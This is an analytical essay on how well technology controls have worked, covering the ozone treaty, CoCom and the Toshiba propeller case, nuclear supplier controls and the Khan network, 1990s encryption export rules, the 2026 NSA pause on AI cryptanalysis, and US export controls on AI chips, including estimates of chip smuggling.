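The response worked quickly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, back to about the level of 2008 to 2012. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall, though with a wide margin of error. The fall came before the pandemic, so the pandemic cannot have caused it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, from which factories make CFC-11, had also risen in eastern China, then dropped a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests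 that factories there were making CFC-11 as well as using it.

More CFC-11 was produced illegally than was emitted, because most of it stays in the foam for years. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Developing countries together had reported less than 50,000 tonnes a year at their legal peak, so illegal production may have exceeded the legal production it replaced. Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of production, so either most of the factories had already closed or the inspectors missed them. The extra foam will leak for decades, but if production has stopped, the added chlorine should stay below 2.5% of the total from other gases.

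The treaty's reporting system relies on what countries declare, so it did not catch any of this. Independent scientists took about five years to notice and publish. Nobody then imposed sanctions on China, and publicity seems to have been enough. China had little reason to defend a few illegal foam makers when legal alternatives were available.

### The ozone layer now

The ozone hole over Antarctica still opens every spring. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (27 million square kilometres) on 18 September, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

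The slower trend is more informative. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year.

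Scientists also estimate when chlorine and similar gases in the stratosphere will return to their 1980 level, and their estimates keep getting later. The 2006 assessment projected 2049, and the 2022 assessment projected 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the change partly to better modelling, but also to emissions of gas that companies made lawfully, including leaks from old equipment and from feedstock.

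The feedstock exemption now looks like the treaty's most damaging mistake. The drafters expected the use of feedstock to decline and about 0.5% of it to leak. An April 2026 study, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), found that its use instead grew by 163% from 2000 to 2024 and that about 3.6% leaks. At current rates, the leaks would delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years, to around 2073. Part of the growth comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs, according to Eos.

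The leaks are legal, so better enforcement would not stop them. Members would have to cap feedstock or limit leakage, and some feedstock users are chemical companies that helped make the phase-out work.

Further cheating would also be hard to find without more measurements. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. Measured emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, already exceed what countries report. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, members discussed new monitoring stations, mainly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them or on new measures against illegal trade.

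## What did export controls on machines, nuclear material and encryption achieve?

Under export controls, some states keep a technology and deny it to others, who then have good reason to buy it elsewhere, steal it or make it themselves. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, set limits for every country that joined, and eventually every country did. Controls on machines probably slowed the Soviet Union, though by how much is disputed. Controls on nuclear material helped keep nuclear weapons rare. Controls on encryption delayed its spread for some years and then collapsed.

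### CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in Paris. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), NATO relied on better equipment to make up for smaller numbers, so it needed to keep militarily useful technology, including dual-use goods, away from the Soviet bloc. CoCom eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

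CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods such as computers and machine tools. An entry on the industrial list usually set a technical threshold, such as a computer's speed or the precision of a cutting machine. A company that wanted to sell something above the threshold to the Soviet bloc or China applied to its own government, which then had to ask the other members. Any of them could block the sale. Changes to the lists also needed every member's agreement.

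CoCom was based on what the Jamestown Foundation's *Can export controls win a new cold war* calls "a gentlemen's understanding", not a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own law. A 1980s paper in the CIA's files concludes that the unanimity rule made the controls stronger when members agreed on them and weaker when their security and trade interests diverged. It also notes that countries outside CoCom could supply many of the listed goods.

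CoCom's supporters mainly credit it with keeping the Soviet Union behind in computers and chips. Western estimates in the 1980s often put the gap at five to ten years. Soviet planners had decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, so their engineers were always working from old designs. The KGB had a section, Line X, for acquiring Western technology. In the early 1980s, KGB officer Vladimir Vetrov gave France documents showing that the section had obtained thousands of items. In late 1983, German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer on their way to Moscow. The Soviet Union would not have gone to this trouble if it could have bought the goods openly.

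But the gap had other causes. Soviet managers earned their bonuses by meeting output targets, which gave them little reason to improve quality, and their factories struggled to produce good chips even from good designs. China's computer industry also remained far behind after CoCom's members eased their controls on China in the mid-1980s, though the comparison is rough. The controls probably added some years to a lag the Soviet Union would have had anyway, but nobody has convincingly separated their effect from that of the other causes.

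### The propeller machines

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for making submarine propellers. A propeller is noisy partly because its blades form bubbles that then collapse, and badly shaped blades form more of them. Cutting an accurate blade takes a milling machine that can move in several directions at once to follow a curved surface. CoCom's rules barred selling such machines to the Soviet Union.

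In 1981 a Soviet import agency, Tekmashimport, used KGB agents and trading companies to approach Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by the electronics maker Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply machines for cutting propellers, and Kongsberg, Norway's state arms company, calibrated them (Bown 2023). The machines could cut smoother propellers from steel or bronze, which made submarines quieter and harder to track (King's College London, *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*).

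Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict, and officials did not check. The original contract was worth about $17 million, and the first machines arrived in 1982 and 1983. A former employee of one of the trading companies wrote to CoCom about the sale in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted the manufacturer's denial. The story became public in 1987, and a group of American congressmen smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress barred the US government from buying Toshiba's products for three years.

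Nobody knows how much quieter the machines made Soviet submarines. In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, an officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information to argue for more submarine spending, so their damage estimates should be treated with some caution. Soviet submarines were also already getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear them.

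CoCom depended on licensing officers in each country, who depended on what exporters told them. The scandal led to better enforcement. The US government worked with Japan and Norway to tighten their controls, and a paper in the CIA's files argues that this cooperation was more useful than mandatory sanctions. Nearly three years later, the National Academies found that Japan was committed to much stricter and more visible enforcement.

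### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is weaker

When the Soviet bloc collapsed, CoCom lost its purpose. In 1991 the National Academies proposed that members stop refusing most industrial exports to the East and instead approve them with conditions on how buyers used them. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members.

Wassenaar keeps detailed lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and its members write them into their own export laws. But each government decides for itself which sales to allow, and no member can veto another's. For certain goods, governments tell each other which licences they have refused or granted. A country can still make a sale that another has refused, though for some items it must inform the others afterwards.

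Wassenaar also has no named target country, and Russia is a member. Changes to its lists require consensus, and Russia has blocked many updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its allies have therefore introduced similar national rules on new technologies such as quantum computers outside Wassenaar. The American controls on AI chips also began outside it.

Better drafting would probably not have solved this, because CoCom's members had accepted a veto over their trade out of fear of a common enemy, and after 1991 they no longer had one.

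### Why nuclear material was easier to control

Governments tried to keep the knowledge of nuclear weapons secret, with little success. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. In 1979 the American government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

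Controls on material have worked better. A simple bomb needs either plutonium or uranium that is mostly uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The usual way to enrich uranium is to spin it as a gas in centrifuges, cylinders in which the heavier atoms drift outwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing that much at 90% enrichment would take about six tonnes of natural uranium and around 5,000 centrifuges of the type Pakistan first used, running for a year. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium from used fuel. Few companies made the special steels, pumps and valves that such plants need.

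Sandberg, too, argues that the general secrets got out, but that the engineering was hard enough to make restricting materials and key components practical. He adds that political pressure on governments had more effect than legal rules.

The main legal agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970. It recognises five states that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five have kept their side of the bargain poorly, and the last treaty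 limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

The treaty also has a built-in difficulty, because a state with a peaceful nuclear programme learns much of what it needs to build a weapon. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND Corporation study, Vermeer (2024) notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons. The programme also produced important parts of the system that now limits nuclear weapons, including the IAEA.

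In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed to sell reactors, enrichment equipment and other listed items only to buyers that accepted inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its secret weapons programme from European companies, and the group added a second list for dual-use goods such as high-strength steel and precision machine tools.

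### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exploited gaps in these lists. From 1972 to 1975 he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. He still needed parts, so he set up a network of agents to buy them in Europe. The agents could often do so legally because export lists covered complete centrifuges more carefully than their components. In 1978, for example, Pakistan bought electrical inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed, from a British company because Britain's rules did not yet list them. Pakistan could probably have made a bomb by the late 1980s, and it tested several in 1998.

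From 1987 Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made components, and a businessman in Dubai handled the orders. In October 2003 Western governments had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where inspectors found crates of centrifuge parts for Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later. He received a pardon and a few years of house arrest.

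Khan's network was the worst known failure of nuclear export controls, but not all of his customers succeeded. Libya bought designs, thousands of parts and plans for a warhead, but assembled only a few small groups of test centrifuges because it lacked the engineers and industry to do more. Iran built enrichment plants, starting from Khan's designs, but it had not built a bomb when Israel and the United States attacked those plants in June 2025, 38 years after its first purchase.

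### Ten states, not twenty-five

In the early 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever built them, although dozens could have. Nine still have them, since South Africa dismantled its weapons. Six of the ten had built them before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and only four have done so in the more than fifty years since.

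By the standard used here, that restriction has held, since nuclear weapons have stayed rare. It is harder to say how much credit export controls deserve. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to choose an alarming figure. Many countries that could have built a bomb did not want one, and allies such as West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States was able to press Taiwan and South Korea to abandon their programmes in the 1970s because both relied on it for defence. Supplier controls probably mattered most for poorer countries without advanced industry, such as Libya, because they had to buy nearly everything.

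### Encryption before export rules mattered

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War the United States classed encryption equipment as a munition, so exporters needed the same kind of licence as arms dealers. This caused few disputes while the equipment was mostly machines and mostly bought by governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, employed most of the country's encryption experts.

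In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Each person has a *public key*, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a *private key*, which only they hold and which decrypts it. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version, now called RSA. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product takes an impractical amount of computing if they are large enough.

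That summer an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' association that discussing such work at a conference with foreigners present might break the export law. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for several months. Stanford's lawyers advised two of Hellman's students not to present their work, so Hellman presented it for them, and nobody prosecuted him.

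The government could also put secrecy orders on patent applications. Sandberg finds that such orders have kept inventions out of public view quite effectively and have discouraged later inventors from building on them, even after the orders were lifted. In 1978 the government imposed orders on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler designed by a group of inventors in Seattle. It withdrew both orders within months, after public protest.

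The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought researchers' voluntary cooperation. In 1981, a committee of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers send their papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers didn't have to make them. Many researchers took part for a while, and the NSA rarely objected.

The voluntary review caused little friction, but it seems to have stopped very little, since the most important papers were already out. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had discovered the main ideas of public-key encryption between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997. Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group found the same ideas independently within about three years. GCHQ's secrecy hardly delayed the discovery, because other people were free to work on the same problem.

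### Short keys

Rules on exporting encryption products had more effect. In 1992 American software companies and the government agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with 250 computers that tried about 100 billion keys an hour. At that speed, the time needed to try every key would have been:

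| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 11 hours |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 82 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^23 years |

A government could do much better than a student. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. No one could build a machine capable of finding a 128-bit key.

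Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. Many companies preferred to make a single product, so Americans often got weak encryption too, although no law restricted their use of strong encryption at home. In 1993 the government offered a compromise, the Clipper chip, which had strong encryption but left a copy of each key with the authorities. Hardly anyone outside the government bought it. In 1996 the software company Lotus tried something similar for its foreign customers, using 64-bit keys but giving the NSA a way to read 24 of the bits, which left the agency only 40 to guess.

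### How the encryption rules came apart

The first problem with controlling encryption exports was that software could be copied. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which gave ordinary people encryption that the NSA probably could not break. Someone posted it on the internet, and it soon spread around the world. Federal investigators examined for three years whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

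In 1995 MIT Press published the full source code of PGP, an encryption program, as a book. The export rules covered software on a disk but did not stop anyone from mailing a book abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

Free-speech law was the second problem. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed by two votes to one in 1999. But the full appeals court then decided to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never ruled, so the case is a weaker precedent than people often suggest.

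The third problem was commercial. Shops and banks could not do business online without encryption that customers trusted, and foreign companies were willing to sell it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the rules cost them sales without keeping strong encryption from anybody, and many members of Congress agreed.

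The government relaxed its encryption controls in stages. It moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Anyone could publish free source code online after notifying the government. Exports to a few sanctioned countries remained illegal.

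Sandberg attributes the failure of the encryption controls mainly to the portability of code and the growth of trade on the internet. Commercial demand was probably decisive. By 2000, PGP had been circulating for almost nine years, and the government had tolerated it because few people bothered to use it. But the government could not force the country's largest software companies to sell an inferior product for long.

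The controls delayed strong encryption in most ordinary products by several years, and the NSA presumably read a lot of messages in the meantime. They also unexpectedly left a security flaw. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could make many browsers and websites use the old export-grade RSA keys, which the software still supported. Cracking one key cost about $100 in rented computing.

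### The NSA and AI research in 2026

The 2026 dispute is over using AI to find weaknesses in encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that company researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One badly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other broke a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

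The next discoveries were handled differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the new American standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses different mathematics and is meant to resist future quantum computers. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

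The statement did not name the vulnerable systems. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of public-key encryption. Tsai (2026) quotes him in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, along with the NSA's warning of 2 December, which urged operators of national security systems to switch at once. British officials said there was no immediate threat.

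*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it.

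VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that all three had, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The joint statement does not mention a pause. The NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do and a requirement to show it any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

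The pause goes further than anything the NSA tried in the 1970s, because asking a company to stop looking for attacks restricts development. Meyer's letter, the secrecy orders and the voluntary review restricted only the diffusion of work already done. The NSA has an advantage it lacked then, because the most advanced work depends on unreleased models that only a few companies have, and those companies have cooperated. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

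Critics doubt that the advantage will last. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has already used up most of the lead. Researchers from other countries might also lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

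Keeping a discovery quiet for a while is much less controversial than slowing research. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, also supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between the companies and the government. But Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects to slowing the research. She argues that people trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her view is also the traditional one among cryptographers. The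 joint statement cites her argument approvingly, which is odd if both companies had paused.

Goldwasser's argument is stronger on the risk that rivals will discover attacks themselves than on the risk that they will steal them. GCHQ's experience suggests that others will find the same weaknesses before long, and defenders need to know which systems to replace first. But once a company has found an attack, a rival can steal it sooner than it could find one itself. The size of that risk depends on how well companies protect their work. If their security is poor, improving it would address the threat directly, and they could keep looking for weaknesses in the meantime.

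## What have the export controls on AI chips achieved so far?

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls restrict the diffusion of chips to slow the development of AI abroad. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are about AI more than semiconductors. The law firm Morrison Foerster similarly describes their aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute needed to develop and deploy leading AI models.

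China has much less compute than the United States, and the controls are part of the reason. But its AI models are only months behind.

### How the controls work

The rules set limits on *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers now use as a unit of compute, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of about 15,800. Since 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The limit can be as low as 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. The H100 and its successor, the H200, have almost ten times the TPP of this lower limit, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours strict controls.

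Companies can design chips to fall just below a threshold. Nvidia's H20, which it made for the Chinese market, had a TPP of 2,368 when the limit for a chip of its density was 2,400. It also had fast memory, which made it good at running models even though it was slow at training them.

Controls on equipment are harder to design around. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the machines that print the finest circuits use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have also restricted some less advanced tools. As a result, SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation of technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Its Taiwanese rival TSMC started mass production at 7 nanometres in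 2018.

TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only exports from American soil would miss them. The *foreign direct product rule* extends American export law to chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which practically every advanced factory uses. The United States can therefore act alone, without the agreement among members that CoCom needed, for as long as foreign factories depend on American suppliers.

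The factories also have to know who their customers are. In 2024 analysts found a part made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under American restrictions since 2019. TSMC stopped supplying another Chinese company, Sophgo, whose chip apparently matched the part. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the export rules, told factories to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted unless there was good evidence otherwise.

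### From the first rule to the rule on renting

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with one another. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as powerful as the H100 but had slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which stopped sales of the H800, and Nvidia turned to the H20.

By 2024 officials were more worried about chips reaching China through other countries. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out, and all other countries faced caps. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes rules on where buyers could install chips and how they had to secure them. The rule also added a control on the unpublished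 weights of some advanced AI models.

Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026, and it kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule. It also removed the control on model weights, so the one attempt to treat a trained model as a controlled export never had any effect.

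US policy on sales to China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the government required a licence for the H20, and in July it relented. The Chinese government then restricted H20 imports. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Supporters of such sales argue that they earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers using American technology.

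BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China with a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and its shipments of any product to China may not exceed half its shipments of that product to American users. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each batch before the batch ships. The presumption of denial still applies to supplying the same chips to Chinese companies in other countries.

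Chinese companies could more easily use chips abroad by renting them. Their engineers could train a model over the internet in a Malaysian data centre full of Nvidia chips, and the rules generally allowed it. The rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) closed most of this route on 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

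The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, which exempts small customers but covers any serious attempt to train a leading model. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across several data centres that work as one. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American companies there. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

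The rule regulates chips but does not cover renting them. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export law to remote use. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. The MATCH Act would press allies to adopt the American controls on chipmaking equipment. In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill.

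### Counting China's chips

Nobody publishes a full count of China's AI chips, so researchers add up estimates from several sources. The table gives these estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same compute.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that China bought legally or made itself | About 1.2 million | To the end of 2025 |
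| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent from cloud providers | 670,000 to 9 million | Estimated in 2026 |
| Huawei's production | About 750,000 | 2026 |
| Nvidia's production, for comparison | About 20 million | 2026 |

The smuggling figure comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Smugglers have to divert chips from legitimate channels and then resell them in China, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at each step. To estimate diversion, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for claims that might be wrong, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. To estimate resale, it multiplied the number of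 dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sells. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and a weighted combination gave 660,000.

The agreement is encouraging, but the uncertainty is very large. Epoch AI thinks the share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. About nine-tenths of the reported total comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. If those missing chips went somewhere other than China, the estimate would fall considerably.

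Trade records support the idea of large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Customs offices often disagree about where goods came from, but rarely by a factor of six. There is also a small retail trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips inside larger contracts with obscure companies.

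Smuggling has grown as the rules have tightened. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the amount of smuggled compute then tripled in 2025, partly because the new chips were more powerful. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China despite the controls between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20.

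Even less is known about how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only put the figure between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, because cloud providers do not publish it. Even the low end roughly equals the smuggling estimate, so the November 2026 rule probably affects at least as much compute as all the smuggling of the previous years.

Epoch AI's figures imply that chips inside China made up about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a higher total of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which includes rented compute. A separate estimate, based on how much work Chinese AI companies do, was 2.8 million, though its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

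Without the controls, China would almost certainly have more AI chips. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and the other restricted countries had accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying in that proportion, it would now have at least twice as many chips as it does. That estimate probably overstates the controls' effect, because American companies have since increased their spending far beyond what Chinese companies could match. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But IFP quotes the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying that "money has never been the problem for us", and that the bans on chips were. DeepSeek belongs to a wealthy hedge fund, however, and other Chinese start-ups may have less money.

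### The case that the controls bought a lead

Supporters of the controls point first to Huawei. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's number. Each has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's chips will have about 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The main reason for the gap is that SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot fit as many transistors on a chip without the machines that the controls deny it. China is unlikely to make its own machines of this kind before 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making chips larger, stacking them and connecting thousands of them together, but Nvidia's chips are also improving. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until at least 2030.

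CFR reached a similar conclusion with assumptions chosen to favour Huawei. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, its total compute would fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States.

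The lead in models is much smaller. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies are six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times as much compute.

The most direct evidence that chips limit Chinese developers comes from the developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually releases a major model every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its rival Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, and one source said that the new rule could push the release into 2027.

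These are forecasts from unnamed people, and Moonshot may keep some of its overseas compute under licence. The source also blamed part of the Z.AI delay on American companies getting better at preventing *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. That part of the slowdown would have happened without any new rule on chips.

### The case that the controls helped China

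Critics think the controls have created the competitor they were meant to hold back. Chinese companies that once bought Nvidia chips by default now have to buy Huawei's, which pays for better chips and gives programmers a reason to write software for them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said China is very close behind. His company loses sales because of the controls, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat, but Chinese companies do have substitutes for Nvidia's chips. Huawei's 2026 output alone provides more compute than all the chips Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

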